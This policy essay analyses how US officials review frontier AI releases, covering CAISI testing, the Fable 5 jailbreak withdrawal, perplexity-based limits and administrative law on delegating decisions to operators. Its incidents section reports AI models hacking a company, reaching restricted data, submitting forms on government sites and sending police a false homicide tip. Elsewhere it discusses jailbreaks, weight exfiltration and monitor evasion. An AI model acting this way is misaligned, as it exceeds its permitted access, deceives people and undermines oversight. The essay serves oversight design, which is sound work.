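The federal government tests advanced AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), these agreements allow testing before public release, and CAISI had also renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

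CAISI has a small budget. The think tank IFP put the center's operating budget at $15 million, while Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* gave $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one specialized chip) on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or 7% of the larger budget figure, for one kind of test on one family of models. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, which a small federal office cannot do.

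The center's position is also insecure. Its responsibilities are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out. In late June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Any such order may not have covered everything, because NIST lists a CAISI assessment of a Chinese model released on June 16. If CAISI stopped publishing, it could still tell officials what it found, but outside experts could not point out its mistakes.

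President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Just Security. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all blacked out.

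Because of the secrecy, the public cannot tell whether the framework has federal staff design and run their own tests or review the company's results, which makes the government's independence hard to judge.

### Whose evidence officials used in June and July

The government stopped a release without waiting for the framework. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on Friday, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source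 familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The known evidence of a jailbreak came from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" and no specific details of the security concern. It later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones could find the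 same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

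Officials described the dispute differently. The White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan noted that the basis for that suspicion remained unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

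Nolan also relayed a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If that is right, officials deserve some credit for seeking a second opinion from a qualified company. But the analysis would still have been Amazon's, and none of these accounts mentions government staff reproducing the jailbreak before the directive went out.

The government had evidence of its own. In a joint exercise by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. That was a good reason to worry about the model's abilities, but it did not show whether Amazon's method gave users those abilities. Government testers had also helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic told Axios that the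 government had explicitly approved the deployment. If so, the government reversed itself within three days. New evidence can justify a reversal, but it is hard to believe that both decisions rested on thorough analysis.

CAISI tested the old safeguards and an improved version, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is reporting the opinion of its own examiners, so the claim needs some caution. If it is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the old safeguards, which the government had found too weak. The improved version blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

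On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers at the government's request, and officials approved them one at a time, The Next Web (2026) reported. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the request followed concerns from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, and that the criteria for approving customers were unclear. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. It released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

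| Decision | Evidence known to have been available | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | A method of getting around the safeguards | Amazon |
| | Suspected China-linked access | Unclear |
| Limit GPT-5.6, June 26 | A preview of the models' capabilities | OpenAI |
| Lift the controls, June 30 | Tests of the old and new safeguards | Anthropic and CAISI |

These events show that the government can refuse a developer, which was one doubt about the official in the imagined case. In June it refused a company worth nearly a trillion dollars within about a day. But an official who refuses on Amazon's word has done no more analysis than one who approves on Anthropic's. The strongest public sign of independent work is in the decision to lift the controls, which the developer wanted.

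The government's later access made it partly dependent on the developer. Anthropic promised federal testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with them, and a large amount of computing power. It also offered evaluations and tools that the government could use across the industry. The offer is generous for an office with CAISI's budget and probably worth accepting, but officials would be examining Anthropic's models partly with Anthropic's own staff, computing power and tests.

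### Perplexity as a limit on scaling

Deciding whether to scale up requires a measure of how capable the next system will be, and developers know the most about the possible measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

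Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Suppose the next four tokens are ones to which it had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

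perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The expression in the outer brackets is the loss. Developers call it pretraining loss when they calculate it for a model that has had only pretraining, and lower is better. Lorica (2026) observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Developers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which an official asked to pay for a training run would want to know.

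Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These figures appear in a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

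Kaplan also argued that developers could make their models' loss look worse while barely reducing the models' ability, and that a limit on pre-training would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to cause misbehavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Few people outside the company could have confidently linked those environments to the incidents.

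Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that models with public weights gained capability 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov did not assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

The easiest way for a developer to get around a limit on pre-training perplexity is to build a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and warned of subtler versions. To catch those, auditors would need to read the developer's training algorithms and data, and perhaps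 retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues still supported the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, but noted that Pachocki had not named one.

Kaplan wanted developers to track not only loss but also overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additional measures would cover more of the danger but leave more to the developer's judgment. Even the index behind Kaplan's comparison consists largely of Anthropic's private benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*, so an outsider could not fully recalculate it.

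Neither company seems to have argued for a measure simply because it suited them. Pachocki conceded that perplexity ignores advances outside pre-training, and his article gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Still, if a single operator had proposed perplexity to the official making the decision, that official would have needed someone who could write a reply like Kaplan's. Anthropic could write one within weeks because it also trains frontier models, but a government project with one operator would have no such rival inside it.

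### How late officials may learn of an incident

Developers sometimes don't know what their own systems have done. Anthropic began looking for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, as PBS reported. On July 30 Anthropic announced three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

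Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that claim, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Even an official who read the July report carefully before approving a deployment in August would have relied on an explanation that Anthropic dropped a month later.

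On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

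IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a message about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. The model had seen nobody, and it left the site's name and contact fields blank. The department, a government body, received the evidence directly, but it would not have known from an anonymous tip that the sender was an AI model.

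Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these cases, and it withheld the organizations' names partly because they asked it to. But readers of the October report had to accept the company's choice of cases and its view of their severity. Members of Congress had already faced this problem with the earlier break-ins. In its first reply to them, Anthropic had not said whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, or who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. They asked again in a follow-up letter released by Representative Casar's office. They also asked what had happened to the unreleased research model, and whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until an outside investigation ended. They noted that OpenAI had held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

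A deciding official should not have to ask such questions by letter. A GOCO contract could require the operator to report every incident within 24 hours of discovering it. That requirement would have helped with incidents the developer already knew about, but the developer did not discover the January break-in until August, so no report would have been due before then.

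## When courts accept an agency's approval of outside work

An official's decision may be lawful even if the official knows only what the operator reports. American courts let agencies use outsiders' facts, advice and even drafts, as long as the agency makes the final decision itself. They have been much less willing to examine how carefully the official considered a decision before signing it. None of the main cases involves AI, so any application to an AGI project is an inference.

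### The official who decides must consider the evidence

In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents sued, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. The law entitled them to a "full hearing", and in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court held that, if the allegation was true, they had not received one. Subordinates could collect, sift and analyze the evidence, but the officer who made the decision had to consider it.

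The dispute returned to the Court in 1938, with facts quite similar to the Tuesday official's situation. The transcript ran to about 10,000 pages. The Secretary had read the agents' brief and the oral argument but had only "dipped into" the record to get a general sense of it. The bureau that had argued the government's side drafted the findings, and the Secretary signed them after changing a few of the rates. The Court threw out the order because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's claims, not because the Secretary had read too little.

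After a further order, the agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary under oath about how the Secretary had studied the record and consulted subordinates. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that this questioning should not have been allowed, because a judge could not be questioned that way either. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows such questioning about a decision with formal findings only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior.

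These rulings create a duty that is very hard to enforce. A critic who suspected that the deciding official had read only a third of the package normally couldn't question the official about it. The duty to consider the evidence also came from a law that entitled the stockyard agents to a hearing, and an AGI project might owe nobody a hearing before it used its own system.

### Facts, advice and drafts from outside

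*U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004) has the clearest statement of what outsiders may do. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide when new telephone companies needed access to older companies' equipment. The FCC passed much of that decision to state regulators. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency can usually delegate a decision to its own staff, but to outsiders only if Congress has authorized it, partly because the public loses track of whom to blame when outsiders decide.

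The court did not object to outsiders supplying facts or advice. But it warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp other people's decisions and call them advice, and that vaguely claiming final authority does not make an unlawful delegation lawful.

Under this ruling, an AGI operator could run the tests and recommend an option. A contract that let the operator expand a model's permissions whenever it judged the results satisfactory would be much riskier, because the operator would be making a deployment decision. It is harder to tell when an official's approval of the operator's advice has become a formality. Courts have dealt with that question most in environmental law, because companies that want federal approval often help write the government's study of their own project.

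*Sierra Club v. Lynn* (1974) concerned the federal housing department's plan to back a developer's debt for a new town near San Antonio, on land that fed the city's water supply. The developer and its consultants had contributed heavily to the environmental statement. The Fifth Circuit accepted this because department staff had actively helped draft the statement and had reviewed, analyzed and judged the material themselves, rather than "reflexively rubber stamping" someone else's work. Two years earlier, in *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission*, another federal appeals court had ruled against an agency that used an applicant's statement in place of its own.

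This test is more useful than the one in the Morgan cases because a court can look at what staff did without asking what anyone was thinking. If a deciding official's four employees had rewritten the options or challenged the operator's analysis, their drafts and comments would show it.

In 2023, Congress amended the National Environmental Policy Act to require agencies to have procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare the environmental statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must then independently evaluate the document and take responsibility for its contents. The amendment does not specify how much checking counts as an independent evaluation.

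The Supreme Court has since ruled, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on what such studies cover and in how much detail. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah and an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court had faulted the statement for including too little about the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage, and the Supreme Court reversed. It is less clear how much deference an agency deserves if the sponsor made those choices and the agency merely accepted them. With an AGI project, a court would probably reach that question only over something like a new data center, since giving 200 researchers access to a program is unlikely to require an environmental statement.

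### The private company behind a phone charge

The most important recent case is about the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telecommunications service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies must pay into the fund, and most American phone bills include a charge for it. The fund paid out about $8.59 billion in 2024. The FCC runs it through a private nonprofit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company. An association of telecommunications companies owns the corporation, and most of the corporation's directors represent the industry or groups that benefit from the subsidies.

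Every quarter, this administrator estimates the programs' costs and adds up the companies' own revenue forecasts. The FCC uses the ratio of costs to revenue to set the charge. If costs are 25% of revenue, a company that expects $100 million in revenue must pay $25 million. Most companies pass the charge on to their customers, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* notes.

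The FCC publishes the rate and then has 14 days to change it. If the agency does nothing, the rate is "deemed approved". In December 2021 the FCC proposed a rate of 25.2%. The nonprofit Consumers' Research and several others asked for 0% instead, arguing that the scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC did nothing, so the 25.2% rate took effect, and the challengers sued.

In *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), nine of the sixteen Fifth Circuit judges who heard the case as a full court agreed with the challengers. The majority wrote that the administrator sets the charge in practice, "subject only to FCC's rubber stamp". It said that before the lawsuit the FCC had never made a substantive change to the amount the administrator proposed, and that the FCC had no documented process for checking the administrator's work. The FCC pointed to three changes. The majority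 dismissed one as rounding .09044 to .091 because some companies' computers could not handle five decimal places, and noted that the FCC had not initiated the other two.

GAO's auditors looked for this kind of evidence in agency files. The judges struck down the charge because of the combination of the administrator's role and Congress's vague instructions to the FCC. Even these judges did not rule that weak review was unconstitutional by itself.

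In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relies on two coal cases. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it had upheld a new version in which boards of coal companies only proposed prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or modify. The majority thought the phone charge was like the second scheme. The FCC appoints the administrator's board, approves its budget and will review its actions afresh if anyone complains. The administrator may not make policy and must ask the FCC if a rule is unclear.

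Kagan also explained why the 14-day rule was not approval by silence. FCC staff receive the cost estimates at least 60 days before the quarter starts and the revenue figures at least 30 days before. The agency can revise both before it sets and publishes the rate. The 14 days only give it time to reconsider a decision it has already made.

The plaintiffs also argued that the FCC approved the numbers too automatically for its approval to mean anything. The majority replied that it is enough if private recommendations cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". It added that a low rejection rate could have several explanations. The FCC might not be paying attention, or the task might be so narrow that there is little to dispute. Disagreements could also be settled privately, since former commissioners told the Court that the administrator shares its figures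 informally beforehand. Aghion and Tirole give a similar warning about counting refusals. The Supreme Court decided that it did not need to know which explanation was true, though an auditor would have tried to find out.

None of the nine justices wrote that the FCC's approval was too casual. The three dissenters did not defend the lower court's view of the FCC's review. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that Congress had unlawfully given the FCC its power to tax, and that this settled the case without considering the administrator. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but doubted that the Constitution has a separate rule against delegating power to private parties.

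Gorsuch listed some questions the case left open. One was whether the FCC had legal authority to pass its responsibilities to a private corporation. Another was whether it violates due process to give such a role to a company whose directors mostly represent groups with a financial stake in larger subsidies. An AGI operator recommending its own next training run would have at least as direct a conflict of interest.

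The plaintiffs challenged the charge for a later quarter, the last of 2025, for which the FCC had proposed a rate of 38.1%, and won on a different argument. In *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (October 2026), a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit canceled the charge because the FCC had broken the Government Corporation Control Act by creating the administrator without specific permission from Congress. The FCC had argued in its brief that it could lawfully consider the administrator's projections in any event.

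The ruling directly affects only one quarter's charge, but its reasoning threatens the basis on which the administrator has operated for nearly thirty years (Lide and Stokes 2026, *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*). The FCC asked the full court on November 30 to rehear the case (Neenan 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*). If the panel's view stands, a department that wants to create its own nonprofit corporation to run an AGI project should get Congress's permission first. Hiring an existing company would not raise the same problem.

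### From a quarterly charge to a deployment

The Supreme Court's rule easily fits the imagined deployment, because nothing happens until the official signs, and the official is free to refuse. The project's lawyers would certainly quote the phrase "regardless of how freely given".

They might not even need the quotation, because the coal cases were about private companies gaining power over other people's businesses. A department that lets its own researchers use its system inside its building may not be regulating anyone, and a court could treat the operator's role as ordinary contracting.

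But most of the circumstances that made the FCC's light review tolerable would be missing in an AGI project. FCC rules set who may receive subsidies and how to calculate them, so the administrator's estimates involve little policy judgment. An AGI operator would choose tests, explain away odd results and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, with far fewer rules to follow. A judge could distinguish the two cases on that basis.

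Mistakes also differ in how easily they can be corrected. If the administrator overestimates costs by $100 million, companies pay too much for three months, and the FCC can lower the next quarter's rate to make up for it. If an operator wrongly concludes that its system cannot get its own weights out of the data center, that mistake can't be corrected the next quarter. A sensible rule would require more review when a decision is hard to undo, but the majority opinion has no such rule for private advice.

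The best legal argument for requiring closer review of more consequential decisions comes from the related doctrine on Congress's delegation of power to agencies. The majority and the dissenters agree that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it delegates more power, and a court could apply the same idea to advisers. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that limits on delegation play "an even more limited role" in national security. If judges treated an AGI deployment as a security matter, higher stakes could lead to less scrutiny.

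Default approval could most easily get a project into legal trouble. Suppose the operating contract provided that a deployment goes ahead unless the official objects by Thursday. This differs from the FCC's similar 14-day rule because the FCC had reviewed the figures and published a rate before the 14 days began. An official who had only just received the package would have made no decision for the deadline to finalize. Under the reasoning in both *U.S. Telecom* and *Consumers' Research*, treating silence as refusal would be much safer.

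### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Standing was easy to show in the phone case because one plaintiff was a company that had to pay the charge. Identifying someone who is injured when 200 researchers start using a new system is much harder.

A nearby resident or a rival company that sued over fear of an escape or a cyberattack might lack standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and human rights groups who feared government surveillance lacked standing because the harm was not "certainly impending". Courts sometimes accept a substantial risk instead, but plaintiffs would struggle to prove one if the operator had all the test results. Being a taxpayer is almost never enough. A company would have standing if the system had already broken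 into its network, but by then it would be too late to prevent the deployment.

If the official refused, the operator could more easily show an injury, since it could point to lost money. It might not win, because the government can usually decide how to use its own property. Still, an official who expects legal trouble only from the operator has a small extra reason to approve.

The project would probably replace a disputed system before a court reached judgment, but the court might still decide the case. Courts normally dismiss cases that no longer matter, with an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate and likely to recur. The Fifth Circuit applied this exception to the phone charge, which lasts three months, and cited a rule of thumb that actions lasting under two years are short enough to qualify. A plaintiff would still have to show that the next deployment was likely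 to affect them in the same way.

### What a court could still review

Someone with standing would also need a law to enforce. OFPP's 2011 letter would not qualify, because it disclaims any role in lawsuits. Persuading a judge that the operator's work was inherently governmental might not help much either. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* explains that if a court applied that label under a constitutional test, the executive branch would not necessarily have to stop contracting the work out.

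People usually challenge agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary ones. Courts might not be able to review scaling decisions under the Act, though. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review how an agency divides up a lump sum from Congress, unless a law restricts the spending. If Congress gave the project $20 billion for AI research without further conditions, courts probably could not review a decision to spend $3 billion of it on one training run. Congress could change that by writing conditions into the law, such as a required finding before each run.

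Secrecy would put more decisions beyond court review. *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) concerned Navy bunkers that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there, so the Supreme Court held that nobody could establish in court whether it had to prepare an environmental impact statement. A classified AGI deployment could create the same difficulty, since plaintiffs can't easily challenge a decision they can't prove was made. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends a case.

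Judges could probably still decide whether Congress had authorized the project, whether the person who signed had the authority to, and whether the agency had skipped a step required by statute, at least if they could do so without classified evidence. They are also reluctant to bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue such claims even though the law left the dismissal itself to the agency's director. Deciding these issues is quite different from asking whether the official understood the tests.

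Courts have looked more closely at approvals after someone has been hurt. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a company that builds military equipment can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) concerned five Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber. The Navy had signed the contractor's drawings, but the Fifth Circuit held that a signature counted as approval only if the government had used its own judgment about the design.

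It is uncertain whether this defense would cover an AI system, or for which kinds of harm. If it did, the operator would have a selfish reason to want an official who asked hard questions, because a careless approval would give the operator less protection.

If the official in the Tuesday example signs on Thursday after reading a third of the package, the approval will probably be lawful. The official has the authority to decide, the operator has only given advice, and hardly anyone could get a judge to examine the decision more closely. The agency would still fail GAO's standard, which is whether it could have developed an option that the operator had not proposed, because its four employees have never used the system.

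## The alternatives and written record a governmental decision needs

To meet GAO's standard, an agency would need workable alternatives and a written record to prove later that it had considered them. GAO and the Department of Energy have detailed advice on both. Most of it is about buildings and weapons, but much of it would also suit decisions about AI systems.

### What makes an alternative real

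Husband and Kaspersen (2012), writing for defense procurement staff, wanted analysts to examine a range of sufficiently different alternatives and evaluate each one adequately. A real alternative is an option that an official with a deadline could choose now, that someone has analyzed with about as much effort as the recommended one, and that nobody designed to be rejected.

By this definition, the Tuesday package may contain only one real option. The official would never choose 900 researchers, and the ten-week wait is a real option only if the package names the tests to be run in that time and the results that would change the decision. Without those, it is just a delay, and most officials would reject it.

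A similar problem arose in planning for lithium production at Y-12, a contractor-run nuclear weapons site in Tennessee where a 300-pound slab of concrete fell from the ceiling of a 72-year-old lithium building. GAO's *DOE Project Management* (2015) found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the site, estimated the cost and schedule of only one of its seven options, a new building at Y-12. The others included leasing space elsewhere and paying outside firms to do the work. NNSA said it would analyze them later, but GAO worried that the early preference for a new building would bias that analysis.

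Options can receive comparable effort even if their write-ups differ in length. In *Phase*, a series of web pages on comparing options, GAO asks analysts to use the same measures and cost categories for every serious option, give a range for each cost estimate, and test how much the result depends on the main assumptions. Analysts can drop an unworkable option early, but GAO asks them to record why.

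No rule lists the alternatives that an AGI project should consider. The ones below are suggestions.

| Decision | Alternative | What the official would need in order to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | A smaller run | A cost, a schedule and a forecast of the system's abilities, as detailed as for the full run |
| Scaling | A pause at a set checkpoint | The tests to run at that point, and other work for the machines |
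| Scaling | No run | A plan for continuing research with the current system |
| Deployment | Internal use only | Controls that keep outsiders from using the system |
| Deployment | Limited users | A named group, and evidence that a group of that size would bring the feared failures to light |
| Deployment | Delay for named tests | The tests, a date for the results, and the results that would lead to refusal |
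| Deployment | Refusal | The costs and benefits of carrying on without the system |

Refusal is the easiest of these alternatives to present unfairly. In a presentation on its environmental reviews, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that analysis of the "no action" option may cover only the negative environmental effects of not going ahead. An official reading such an analysis would learn what harm inaction might do, but not what harm it would avoid. An operator could similarly count the cost of idle machines but leave out the accidents that refusal would prevent. As in the model of controlled options, the operator could then win approval for more than the official wanted.

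### How GAO would compare them

*Appendix XI* of GAO's cost estimating guide summarizes 22 best practices for an analysis of alternatives. GAO compiled them from the policies of government and private organizations and revised them after experts commented, so they are informed opinion rather than a tested method.

GAO distinguishes three roles. The customer defines the need and carries out the decision, a team compares the options, and a decision-maker signs. An AGI operator would both compare the options and carry out the decision.

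GAO wants the customer to choose the criteria and their weights before the analysis begins. Suppose analysts score two options out of ten on speed and safety. Starting with 200 researchers gets 8 for speed and 5 for safety, while waiting gets 3 for speed and 9 for safety. If the two criteria count equally, starting with 200 researchers wins by 6.5 to 6. If safety counts for 60%, waiting wins by 6.6 to 6.2. Anyone who can set the weights after seeing the scores can therefore choose the winner.

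The Energy Department was slow to adopt such practices. GAO's *DOE and NNSA Project Management* (2014) found that the department's requirements conformed to one of the 24 practices on an earlier list. Analyses for three NNSA projects conformed to 6, 8 and 11. By then, NNSA had spent billions of dollars designing and partly building several large projects before reconsidering the alternatives. In June 2015 the department began requiring its capital projects to follow GAO's practices. GAO still judged the department's analysis for a new ventilation system at its nuclear waste repository in New Mexico unreliable, and concluded that the department could not be confident in the option it had picked in December 2015.

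### Which rules are still in force

GAO's practices are binding only if an agency adopts them. The Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), an order approved in August, adopts them for capital projects above a threshold of at least $50 million. It requires the program office to conduct an analysis of alternatives independent of the contractor responsible for construction. The order also warns that a project's owner should never be the only one to estimate its cost, because the owner has a conflict of interest.

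A new data center would probably come under this order, but a training run might not. According to GAO, in 2014 the department counted intellectual property as a capital asset only if it had an estimated useful life of at least two years, and a frontier model may be out of date much sooner. Giving researchers access to a finished model is not an acquisition, so the order probably would not cover it.

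The order also lets the department give the contractor that runs the laboratory authority over projects below $300 million and some larger ones. In July, GAO reported that the department's Office of Science had already delegated approval of 20 projects at nine laboratories to the laboratory directors, who are contractor employees. Officials said this could save time and money, but GAO warned that it could reduce federal oversight. These are construction and equipment projects, but the same approach in an AGI project would let the operator approve some of its own proposals without an official's signature.

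The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) completed the repeal of the government-wide environmental review regulations in January. The law firm Pillsbury describes each agency's own procedures as the main framework now. The Act still applies, and a February rule in the Federal Register (2026) restates its requirements, including that agencies "study, develop, and describe" feasible alternatives and disclose any irreversible commitment of resources.

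The Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Implementing Procedures* (July 13, 2026) are nonbinding guidance. They apply the 2023 amendment on studies drafted by a project's sponsor, and add that the study must disclose who prepared it and that the department must issue the decision itself. An AGI project could divide the work the same way, even for deployments that need no environmental study.

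### What the record should contain

A good record would begin months before the decision. The list below gives its contents in chronological order, with what a reader could learn from each item but not from a signature.

1. The question and the thresholds, as officials fixed them before testing. A reader can check that the standard came before the scores.
2. The test plan and every change to it, with the date and the person who asked for it. If the operator replaced a hard test with an easier one in the fifth week, the final results would not show it.
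3. All the results, including those the operator discarded and its reasons for discarding them. A reader can then judge whether the tests were really faulty.
4. The author of each part, along with the drafts. This shows whether the government wrote its own reasons or copied them.
5. Objections from the operator's staff and the government's, in the objectors' own words. The senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch never heard that engineers still disagreed.
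6. The official's questions and the answers. These are the best evidence of what the official understood at the time.
7. The reasons for rejecting each alternative. An official who never seriously considered an option will struggle to give a specific reason for rejecting it.
8. The conditions for reversal, meaning the events that would make the official withdraw approval, who would notice them, and how quickly the operator could switch the system off. A reader can see whether anyone planned for the decision to be wrong.

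GAO recommends putting the whole analysis, including its assumptions, in one document that a reviewer from outside the project can follow. The official would not have to read the whole document before signing. A memo of perhaps ten pages could give the reasons for the decision and refer to the document for the rest.

Assumptions are easy to leave out even when the analysis is good. GAO's *AOA Process Reliability Assessment* describes a 2014 study of a new amphibious vehicle for the Marine Corps. The study fully met 15 of the 22 practices and GAO considered it reliable, but it lacked a full list of assumptions. The Marines had asserted that the wheeled vehicle would move through soft soil as well as tracked ones, and Pentagon reviewers recommended more tests to verify this. An operator's claim that its monitoring will work as well for 200 people as it did for five testers is a similar assumption.

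### The same approval with two different records

In this invented example, an operator recommends letting 200 researchers use a new system for four weeks, in one-hour sessions on machines with no outside connection. Software will monitor the sessions and flag suspicious ones for people to check. In a final test, testers made 100 attempts to get around the system's restrictions, and the monitor caught 97, above the pass mark of 95. The official approves the recommendation without changing a word.

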